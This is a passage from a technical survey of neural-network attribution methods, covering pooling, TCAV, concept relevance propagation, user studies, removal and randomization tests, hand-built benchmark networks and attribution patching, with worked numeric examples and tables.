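Here a is the steady part of the signal and d is the alternating part. Suppose the model is f = x₁ − x₂ and the input is (5, 3). Gradient times input gives contributions of 5 and −3, which add up to the output of 2. In the new units, a = 4, d = 1 and f = 2d, so the contributions are 0 for a and 2 for d. Both explanations are correct and complete, but only the second makes it obvious that the model ignores the steady part.

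When the timing of an event in a signal matters, positions in time may be more informative units than frequencies.

### Adding scores together

Pooling contributions means adding the scores of several features to get one score for the group. If a pixel's red, green and blue values have scores of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the pixel's pooled score is 0.4. The group scores add up to the same total as the individual scores.

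Montavon and colleagues give two examples with larger groups. In one, researchers divided each photograph into the box around the object and everything outside it, to measure how much a model relied on the object's surroundings. In the other, a network used recordings from electrodes on the scalp to tell whether a person was imagining moving the right hand or a foot. Researchers added up each electrode's scores over time and used the totals to map the parts of the brain that contributed to the network's decision.

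Positive and negative scores cancel when they are in the same group. Suppose an animal's face and its collar each have two pixels:

| Region | Pixel scores | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 10, −9 | 1 | 19 |
| Collar | 2, 1 | 3 | 3 |

The sum ranks the collar first. This ranking correctly reflects each region's net contribution, but it hides the strong evidence in the face, both for and against the class. Summing absolute values reveals that evidence but also adds up noise. If 10,000 background pixels have scores that alternate between 0.01 and −0.01, their sum is 0 and the sum of their absolute values is 100. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately, as 10 and −9 for the face, shows the evidence on both sides, but noise still builds up in each total. A large region can also get a high total from many unimportant pixels.

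Sensitivity scores are squared derivatives, so they never cancel when pooled. If two pixels have derivatives of 3 and −3, their pooled score is 18, even though brightening both by the same small amount would not change the output. Montavon and colleagues do not list pooling as an option for guided backpropagation, because that method's scores do not divide up the output.

Pooling produces larger units, but each unit is still a region of the image. A high score for a bird's head does not show whether the model responded to its colour, its shape or the texture of its feathers.

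### Testing a model for a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept such as "striped" instead of to a pixel. The user defines the concept by collecting example images, such as pictures of striped objects, and a set of random images. The network processes both sets, and a linear classifier learns to separate their activations in one chosen layer. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped examples.

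Let a(x) be the layer's activations for an image x, and let h be the function that the rest of the network applies to them to get the logit of a class. The concept sensitivity is the derivative of the logit along v:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

In a layer with two neurons, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive:

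TCAV score = (number of zebra images with S > 0) / (number of zebra images)

The score describes a whole class, unlike an attribution, which explains one prediction. It has the limits of a derivative, so a positive S shows that more stripes would raise the logit, not how much the stripes in the photograph contributed. It also ignores size, counting a sensitivity of 0.001 the same as one of 10.

A set of images chosen at random also yields a vector, and that vector can get an extreme score. In the last layer before the logits, for example, the gradient is usually the same for every image, so any single vector scores either 0 or 1. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it does not. Later users often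 do fewer runs; *E-TCAV* (2026), for instance, uses 30 vectors per concept. *α-TCAV* (2026) attributes part of the method's instability to counting each image as either 0 or 1, which can leave the score with a large variance.

In two widely used image networks, "striped" was important for zebras and "red" for fire engines. In one layer "dotted" also scored high for zebras, but it failed the significance test. Some results suggested bias, such as a high score for "female" in the class "apron". In a medical network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, a type of aneurysm typical of a more severe grade scored fairly high for grade 1. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight.

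These results depend on v representing the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that it may not, for the same reason that suppressor variables mislead gradients. Suppose one neuron's activation, a₁, is the concept plus noise, and a second neuron's activation, a₂, is the same noise alone. As in the earlier example with two measurements, the classifier subtracts the noise, so v points along (1, −1), while the concept's true direction is (1, 0). If the logit is a₁ + 2a₂, its derivative is 1 along the true direction but negative along v. The TCAV score is then 0, even though the concept raises the logit in every image.

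*Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that vectors for different concepts can be entangled and a vector can depend on where in the image the concept appears. TCAV can also test only concepts that someone has thought of, so a user who never suspects a copyright tag will not collect the examples needed to test for one.

### Splitting a heatmap by internal feature

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP), which starts from the network's own internal features, so nobody has to name a concept in advance. CRP runs LRP backwards from the class score as usual, but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero. The relevance that reaches the pixels forms a heatmap for that channel alone.

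For example, Network A returns the larger of two numbers. At the input (3, 2), CRP splits the positive-rule scores of (2, 1) into (0.5, 0) from the unit x₁ − x₂ and (1.5, 1) from the unit x₁ + x₂.

The average of network B and its mirror image also has the heatmap (2, 1), but CRP splits its scores differently, into (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (1.5, 0). CRP therefore distinguishes two networks with identical heatmaps.

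A person still has to work out what each channel represents, usually by looking at the images that activate it most. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues instead choose the images in which the channel was most relevant, because a channel can be active without affecting the prediction. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mostly marked the head. CRP showed separate channels for a red spot and black eyes there, but the most relevant feature was a dotted texture on the body.

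In another photograph, which the network classified as a safe, the heatmap marked a watermark. Several channels responded to it, and their most relevant images suggested that they detected white lettering. The researchers switched off the 20 most relevant of these channels one after another. The network's confidence changed, but it could still recognise the safe, so the watermark had helped but was not decisive. One of the channels also detected a puma's whiskers and the threads of spiders' webs, so deleting it permanently could make the network worse at recognising other classes.

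The researchers named the channels based on their subjective readings of example images. The method is also easiest to interpret if each channel represents one concept, but Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that a concept is generally spread over several channels. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of internal features from a network's activations, are a later attempt to address this problem.

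### Whether people can tell what a model relies on

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues compared TCAV with heatmaps on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each. They trained several networks, varying how often the caption was wrong, and tested them on photographs without captions. If a network remained accurate, they concluded that it relied mainly on the picture. This test is approximate, since a network might use captions when they are present and manage without them otherwise. The TCAV scores agreed closely with the test results.

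Fifty online workers then looked at heatmaps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and judged how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues ran a similar test with a black border around each image. One network had learned to use the border and another had not. Groups of 25 people each saw explanations from one of five methods and decided whether the border had influenced the prediction. The table shows how often they were right for three of the methods:

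| Method | Network that used the border | Network that did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The group with integrated gradients did no better than guessing but reported the highest confidence, about 77%. Participants did best with the CRP explanations but rated them the least clear. In both studies, the inventors of a rival method tested the heatmaps. Participants looked for one artificial cue they had been told about, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

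### Whether attributions help people predict a model

If people understand a model, they should be able to predict its output for new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested this with 32 students, who gave 2,166 answers about two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The students made predictions without explanations, then repeated them after seeing explanations. Half of the networks' outputs were wrong, so guessing the true answer did not help.

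Of the five kinds of explanation, only LIME, a perturbation method, is a standard attribution method. On the income data it raised the students' accuracy by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. For film reviews the gain was 1 point, which could easily be chance. When students predicted the effect of editing an input, an explanation that compared the input with a typical example raised their accuracy by 9.5 points. The 11-point and 9.5-point gains were the only statistically significant results in 20 comparisons, so even they need confirmation. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could have missed moderate benefits.

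Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger test of gradient-based methods. They recruited 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed the screening. Each person saw 15 images with the model's predictions, in three sessions, and most groups also saw heatmaps. After each session they predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps. The results below are accuracy relative to a group that never saw an explanation, so a score above 1 means that the heatmaps helped:

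| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84% of its outputs in the last session, compared with 63% for those who saw no heatmaps. SmoothGrad also helped significantly with this model. The second model classified leaves from two families that can't be told apart even by shape, and the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all helped people predict its outputs. None of the methods helped with the third model, which often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

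Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look without showing them what to look for there. Snow and grass are easy to tell apart once a heatmap points to the background. A heatmap that points to a fox's ears is less useful, because both of the species being compared have ears and the difference may lie in their exact shape. Consistent with this, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But the pattern comes from only three datasets, which also differ in other ways.

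### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use explanations to judge if a prediction is correct, in 19 studies of 50 participants each. In one study, participants saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM heatmap for the model's prediction, without the names of the species. They believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones.

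In a harder task, participants saw heatmaps for four possible species and had to choose the correct one. When the model was right, they chose correctly 71% of the time. When it was wrong, this fell to 26%, about the 25% expected from guessing, though they still identified the model's choice 54% of the time. The heatmaps thus carried some information about the model's choice but almost none about whether it was a mistake. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of HIVE's questions about a different kind of explanation, which compares parts of an image with learned examples.

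An explanation is plausible if it looks convincing to people and faithful if it accurately reflects what the model does. The two can conflict. For the older model that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a heatmap highlighting the tag is faithful but looks like an error. Someone who chose an attribution method by how sensible its heatmaps looked would therefore prefer one that highlighted the horse, which would hide the model's fault.

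Users' opinions of an explanation don't reliably show how well it helps them predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed the reasons for the output, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions by the students. A combination of several explanations got some of the best ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy.

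A faithful explanation can also be useless. Colin and colleagues point out that a full list of a network's weights is entirely faithful, but nobody could predict the network's behaviour by reading it. They also compared their results with a common automated test of faithfulness, which removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the class score falls. Methods that did better on this test were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less useful. Either the more faithful heatmaps are harder to use, or the test measures faithfulness poorly.

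## Testing whether an attribution is right

A wrong heatmap is hard to recognise because people usually don't already know which features the network relies on, which is what the heatmap is meant to show. If a heatmap for a photograph of a husky highlights the snow, the method may have failed, or the network may really rely on snow.

Most tests check something that should be true if an attribution is right, for example that removing the highest-scoring pixels lowers the class score. A few researchers instead build the network themselves, so they know the correct attribution in advance.

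### Removing the highest-scoring features

Pixel-flipping, which Bach and colleagues introduced along with LRP, removes features in order of their scores, highest first. The user replaces each feature in turn with a neutral value such as zero and records the output, until no features are left. The recorded outputs form a curve. If the scores are good, the output falls early, so the area under the curve is small.

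For the larger-of-two function at (3, 2), gradient times input gives the scores (3, 0), so the test removes the first number first. The output falls from 3 to 2 and then to 0, and the area under the curve is 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. LRP's positive rule gives network B the scores (1, 2), so the test removes the second number first. The output stays at 3 before it falls to 0, and the area is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. A smaller area is better, so the first ranking correctly does better on the test. But the scores (2, 1) would also get 3.5, because the test uses only the order of the scores, not their sizes.

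A single pixel rarely matters in a photograph, so researchers usually remove patches. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this test than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

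Removal tests can mislead because an image full of grey or blurred patches looks like nothing the network saw in training. The network's output may fall because the image is strange, even if the patches held nothing important. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a 50-layer residual network dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the images still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the original network could not use it.

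### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test, and replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. Then they train five new networks from scratch on the altered images. The better the ranking, the more accuracy the new networks should lose. As controls, they also remove pixels at random and with an edge filter, which finds sharp changes in brightness without using the network.

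Removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels, on three datasets of photographs and at every level of removal from 10% to 90%. Averaging the scores over noisy copies of the image with SmoothGrad did not help. Two related methods did far better than random removal. One squares the scores before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance across the noisy copies.

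Some of the failure seems to come from the sign of the scores. When Hooker and colleagues squared the basic scores without averaging, all three methods did slightly better than random. Squaring cannot change a ranking by absolute value, so the original rankings presumably used signed scores, which put pixels with large negative scores last even though the output depends strongly on them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that much of the gain from squaring and averaging together remains unexplained.

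A retrained network may rely on features that the original ignored, as in Shah and colleagues' test. If two features always have the same value and one is removed, the retrained network can use the other without losing accuracy. Hooker and colleagues discuss this redundancy and recommend testing many levels of removal, since accuracy should fall once all the copies are gone.

A less obvious case is Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration that retraining is necessary. They made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained the signal, and removed the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone, which they consider the right result. However, all 16 features contained the same random noise, so a model could use the 12 to cancel the noise in the other four. This makes the 12 suppressor variables, like x₂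 in the model x₁ − x₂. The original model may well have needed them, even though a retrained model can manage without them. ROAR thus measures whether the removed features held information that the remaining ones lack, which is more a property of the data than of the original network.

ROAR may also favour smooth heatmaps. If a method selects scattered pixels, a new network can guess each missing pixel from its neighbours, but not when a whole region is missing. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports this pattern on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are coarse and smooth, was among the best methods. When the researchers smoothed the heatmaps of their own method, the method did about as well as Grad-CAM.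 *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise reports a persistent bias related to blurriness, both in ROAR and in a variant called ROAD.

### Continuity

Montavon and colleagues propose a requirement that involves no removal. If two inputs are nearly the same and the network's outputs for them are too, their explanations should also be nearly the same. To quantify this, they look for the pair of inputs x and x′ with the largest value of

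‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in the scores, and the denominator is the distance between the inputs. A low maximum for this ratio means the explanation changes gradually.

The earlier example, with one input on each side of the larger-of-two function's kink, gives these ratios:

| Method | Scores at (3.01, 3) | Scores at (3, 3.01) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
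| Gradient times input | (3.01, 0) | (0, 3.01) | 426 |
| Positive rule, network A | (1.51, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.51) | 1.4 |
| Positive rule, network B | (0.01, 3) | (0, 3.01) | 1.4 |
| The same scores for every input | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

Moving the two inputs ten times closer together makes the first ratio about ten times larger, so it has no upper limit.

The last two rows show that continuity guarantees little about whether an attribution is right. At (3.01, 3), the positive rule gives nearly all the credit in network B to the smaller number, yet it does as well on this test as it does for network A. Scores that ignore the input do best. The jump in the first row also isn't clearly a mistake, since the output does switch from following one number to following the other.

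A low score is also weak evidence of what a network has learned. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues used a similar measure, the largest change in an explanation under small changes to the input. When they replaced an image network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, the score for integrated gradients rose only from 0.29 to at most 0.45.

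### Randomizing the network or its labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested attribution methods by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones. An attribution is supposed to explain what a particular network has learned, and it can't be doing that if it looks the same after the weights are replaced.

Adebayo and colleagues' parameter test replaces trained weights with random ones. In one version, they started with the last layer and worked down to the first, comparing the new heatmap with the original after each step. In the other, they randomized a single layer each time and kept the trained weights in the rest.

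For their data test, they instead shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, because it has learned no real connection between the images and their classes. Its heatmaps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the parameter test on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, and both tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared heatmaps using Spearman rank correlation, which measures whether two heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. They calculated it with both the signed scores and their absolute values. They also used two measures that compare heatmaps as images, one of which was the structural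 similarity index (SSIM).

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's scores by Grad-CAM's, failed. In the parameter test, the heatmaps from the two failing methods hardly changed even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector. People can easily mistake highlighted edges for an explanation, because they expect the evidence to be at an object's edges.

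Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. When the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the last layers were randomized. With absolute values it stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomization. The correlation and the outline persisted because both methods multiply by the input. For example, if an image has the pixel values (0, 0, 2, 9) and the gradients of the last two pixels are 1 and −1, the scores are (0, 0, 2, −9). If random weights reverse both gradients, the scores become (0, 0, −2, 9), but a heatmap of their absolute values looks the same.

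Kokhlikyan and colleagues confirmed this by leaving out the multiplication. Without it, heatmaps from integrated gradients looked random once a few layers of the image network had been randomized. In a language model that classified film reviews, randomizing the weights changed the integrated gradients scores even with the multiplication. A word's score is the sum of the scores across its embedding, where positive and negative values largely cancel, and an embedding has no visible outline for the multiplication to preserve.

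### What the randomization tests measure

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some methods failed because of the images used in the tests. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a heatmap for a trained network should highlight the digit. A heatmap for an untrained network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two heatmaps can then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights.

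They therefore designed tasks in which the right heatmap would not cover everything in the picture. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as a cup of espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the class. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant object for a network trained on this task, but both objects for an untrained network. It passed the test this time, and Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in such tests to prefer plain gradients.

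Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists mostly of example heatmaps, and it leaves some doubt about guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues found that this method barely responds to a network's last layers. Training on a new task can also change the early layers, so a method could pass Yona and Greenfeld's test and still miss what the last layers do. But their experiment does show that failing on one set of images doesn't prove a method fails in general, a point that *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also makes.

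Binder and colleagues have two objections to using the parameter test to rank methods. The first is that it rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1, the factor is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A "method" that returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which gives gradient-based methods an unfair advantage.

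The second objection is that randomizing the last layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the later layers cannot respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful attribution should therefore give the grass a score of zero in both cases. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove that if the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, the smaller activations have at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive total from the larger ones after random weighting. In a residual network, the shortcut connections carried most of the signal past a randomized layer. The logits remained similar, so it was correct for the heatmap to remain similar too.

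This helps explain why guided backpropagation and LRP did badly on the parameter test but well when Binder and colleagues removed patches. Several of them helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but the argument about noise does not depend on that. They do not dispute that an attribution should change when a network's behaviour does, but they recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has any effect, not to compare methods that pass.

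Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. In their first version, they averaged each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomized the layers from first to last. Gradient-based methods did worse than before, as expected if noise had helped them. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so by this measure noise accounts for a small part of the differences.

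Their second version does not compare heatmaps directly. It sorts the scores of a heatmap into bins and calculates the entropy H, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The result is the relative increase after randomizing the whole network:

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

If the scores fill two bins equally before randomization and four bins equally afterwards, H rises from 0.69 to 1.39 and the result is 1. This version needs no similarity measure, but it assumes that a random network should have more complex explanations than a trained one. That seems plausible for photographs, though I see no reason it must hold for every network.

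A method can also pass because someone has adjusted it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and LRP so that the classes compete for each pixel, which sets some scores to zero. Both methods then pass. The adjustment may well improve the heatmaps, but passing the test is weak evidence that it does. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation methods, calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Given Binder and colleagues' second objection, this sensitivity is necessary only when the new weights change how the network responds to its input.

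### Networks with known answers

The most direct test is on a network whose computation is already known. Shah and colleagues approximated this with BlockMNIST by planting a cue in the training data, but a trained network may have learned something other than the planted rule. Setting the weights by hand removes this doubt.

*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) does so for networks that classify molecules. Each of its 14 graph neural networks detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms and bonds. In these networks, every atom is a node that repeatedly receives messages from the atoms it is bonded to. The researchers chose the weights so that the layers check for the motif piece by piece, and they found no errors on millions of real molecules. A correct attribution should score every atom in the motif higher than every atom outside it.

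They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a random atom from the motif scores higher than a random atom outside it. A perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Each network came in two versions, which differ only in how the last step combines the atoms into one output. The first takes the maximum over the atoms. The second has an output that levels off at 1 once the motif is present. The averages over the 14 motifs were:

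| Method | Maximum | Output levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.987 | 0.989 |

The two scores of 0.500 clearly result from saturation, because the output is flat at the actual molecule. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros avoids this problem. In the second version, it ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs.

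Its failures are more interesting. For one motif, it gave an imperfect ranking in about 15% of molecules. This motif contains a nitrogen atom that may have three or four carbon neighbours, and the network handles the two cases in separate circuits. One unit checks for four carbons. Integrated gradients scales the whole molecule by a fraction α on the way from the baseline, and each message is a product of three scaled numbers, so the unit has the value

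ReLU(4α³ − 3)

The activation is zero until α reaches about 0.91. Beyond that point, strengthening any of the four carbons raises it, including one carbon outside the motif. The increase passes through the later layers to the output, and integrated gradients attributes part of the increase to the outside carbon. In one molecule, this carbon scored higher than some atoms of the motif.

Matuszek and colleagues count this as an error because the network detects the motif with or without the extra carbon. It is an error if the attribution is read as a functional explanation of which atoms the decision requires. But the extra carbon does determine which circuit detects the motif, and a "partly present" carbon can make the detection fail. Integrated gradients accurately described how the output changes along its path, but the path runs through molecules that cannot exist.

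They then built a network to make the problem worse. Integrated gradients perfectly explains a simple one-layer network that detects a motif in which a carbon has one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen. The new network has six layers, most of which only multiply the same signals by one that is on for every atom with a neighbour, then pass them along. Both networks make the same predictions on real molecules. But for the new network, integrated gradients gave a perfect ranking for only 7.60% of molecules, because some of the credit went to neighbouring atoms.

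This does not violate implementation invariance, because the two networks compute different functions. They agree on real molecules but not on the scaled ones between the baseline and the input, much as networks A and B differ on negative numbers. The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds, because two networks can agree on every input that anyone will ever give them and still get different attributions.

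Another of their networks, built in a more conventional way, represents an oxygen atom as a list of zeros. The baseline is also all zeros, so the oxygen gets zero attribution from integrated gradients even when the network's output depends on it, just as a black pixel does with a black baseline. Integrated gradients produced no perfect rankings for this network across 9,999 molecules, and its AUROC was 0.71.

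Hand-built networks can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happens, but not how often it happens in trained networks. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to declare one method better than another.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

A method could pass all these tests and still not help anyone find a fault. A developer checking a new model does not know which cue to look for, unlike the participants in the user studies described earlier.

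Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim examined this situation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted cues in training images, so they knew which networks had come to rely on them. They then tested whether explanations would reveal this reliance to someone who did not know about the cue. The methods they tested, which included attributions and concept-based explanations, were ineffective, especially for cues that do not stand out as objects, such as a blurred background. Attributions could also suggest that a network relied on a cue when it did not.

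Blur is a hard case because a heatmap shows only which parts of an image matter. If a network relies on background blur, even a perfect heatmap highlights only the background, and a user will more likely suspect the scenery than the camera's focus. A copyright tag is much easier to find because it is confined to one spot and looks out of place, so the 2017 horse example, though a real success for attribution, was an easy case.

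### Disagreement between methods

Without an answer key, researchers can't always rely on agreement between attribution methods, because the methods often disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem.

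Some of it is no conflict at all, because the methods answer different questions. For the larger-of-two function at (3, 2), the earlier sections arrived at all of these scores:

| Method | Scores | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | (1, 0) | Which number would change the output if it changed slightly? |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (3, 0) | How does the output build up as both numbers grow together from zero? |
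| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 4) | (0.6, −1.6) | How does the output change on the straight line from (0, 4)? |
| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | (2, 1) | How much does each number add, averaged over the order of adding them? |
| Positive rule, network B | (1, 2) | How much does each number send through the units of this network? |

All five calculations are correct. The rank correlation between the second and third rows is 1, although the second number has no credit in one row and a large negative contribution in the other. The rank correlation between the fourth and fifth rows is −1.

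Rank correlation can also exaggerate a disagreement. Suppose two methods give four features the scores (5, 0.02, 0.01, 0) and (5, 0, 0.01, 0.02). Both methods attribute nearly everything to the first feature, but their rank correlation is only 0.2 because they order the three negligible scores differently. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, also trace inconsistent results to comparisons by rank. Their simulations show that the scaling and encoding of the data also affect the quality of explanations.

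Attribution methods can disagree because they measure different things or because of defects. Noisy gradients, too few points along an integration path, and rules that lose information from later layers are defects whatever a method is meant to measure. A median correlation cannot separate these causes. To find out whether two methods really conflict, a user first has to use the same output, baseline and units for both, and few comparisons do so.

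### What a passed test supports

Suppose a heatmap highlights the tag on a horse photograph, and the method that produced it has passed every test above. The removal test shows that hiding the top-ranked pixels lowers the "horse" score more than hiding the same number of other pixels, given the chosen filler. The randomization test shows that the heatmap depends on the network's weights and is not just the output of an edge detector. If the method also succeeded on hand-built networks, it can recover the kinds of rules built into them from similar networks.

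The user can't yet say that the network recognises horses by the tag. Most of these results are averages over many images, and a method with a good average can be wrong about this image. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that a feature's contribution doesn't determine what happens when the feature changes. But the user can easily test the specific claim suggested by the heatmap without any attribution method, by covering the tag on horse photographs and pasting it onto photographs of other things, then seeing whether the prediction changes.

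## Applying gradients to the network's internal parts

Covering the tag on a horse photograph tests how changing part of the input affects the output. Researchers can run the same kind of experiment inside a network by changing one internal activation and recording how the output changes. Many mechanistic explanations start from such experiments, or from gradients that predict their results.

### Activation patching

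Activation patching compares two inputs that differ in whatever the researcher wants to study. The network processes both, and the researcher stores its activations. The network then processes one of the inputs again, but this time the researcher overwrites the activation of a single component with its value for the other input. The component can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define its effect as the resulting change in the output:

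effect = M(a′) − M(a)

Here, a is the component's original activation, a′ is its activation for the other input, and M is a number computed from the output, such as a logit or the difference between two logits.

Cirillo and colleagues apply this to a transformer that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of one MLP (the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, which processes each position separately) with its output for a vacuum cleaner. Patching the MLP in the first layer raised the vacuum cleaner logit from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the prediction to "vacuum cleaner". Patching the MLP in the second or third layer also changed the prediction. The experiment shows where information that can determine the predicted class passes through the network, but not what the network does with it.

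Testing each component takes a separate run, which is a problem for large models. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### Attribution patching

A gradient can estimate all these effects together. If M is a smooth function of the activation, a Taylor expansion around a, without its remainder, gives

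effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

The dot means each coordinate's change is multiplied by its derivative and the products are added. Neel Nanda named this method attribution patching. Backpropagation passes through every layer, so one backward pass gives the gradients for all components. That pass and two forward passes to get the activations are enough to estimate every effect for a pair of inputs.

This is the Taylor formula for input features applied to internal activations, with the second input as the baseline. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call it "essentially identical" to gradient times input with a baseline. The sign depends on the direction of the comparison. If a component contributes 0.5 relative to the baseline, replacing its actual value with its baseline value has an effect of −0.5.

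### Networks A and B from the inside

For networks A and B, take (3, 2) as the input and (0, 0) as the baseline. All hidden units are zero at the baseline, so a unit's contribution is its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to it:

| Network | Hidden unit | Activation | Derivative | Contribution | Output without the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
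| A | x₂ − x₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| A | x₁ + x₂ | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
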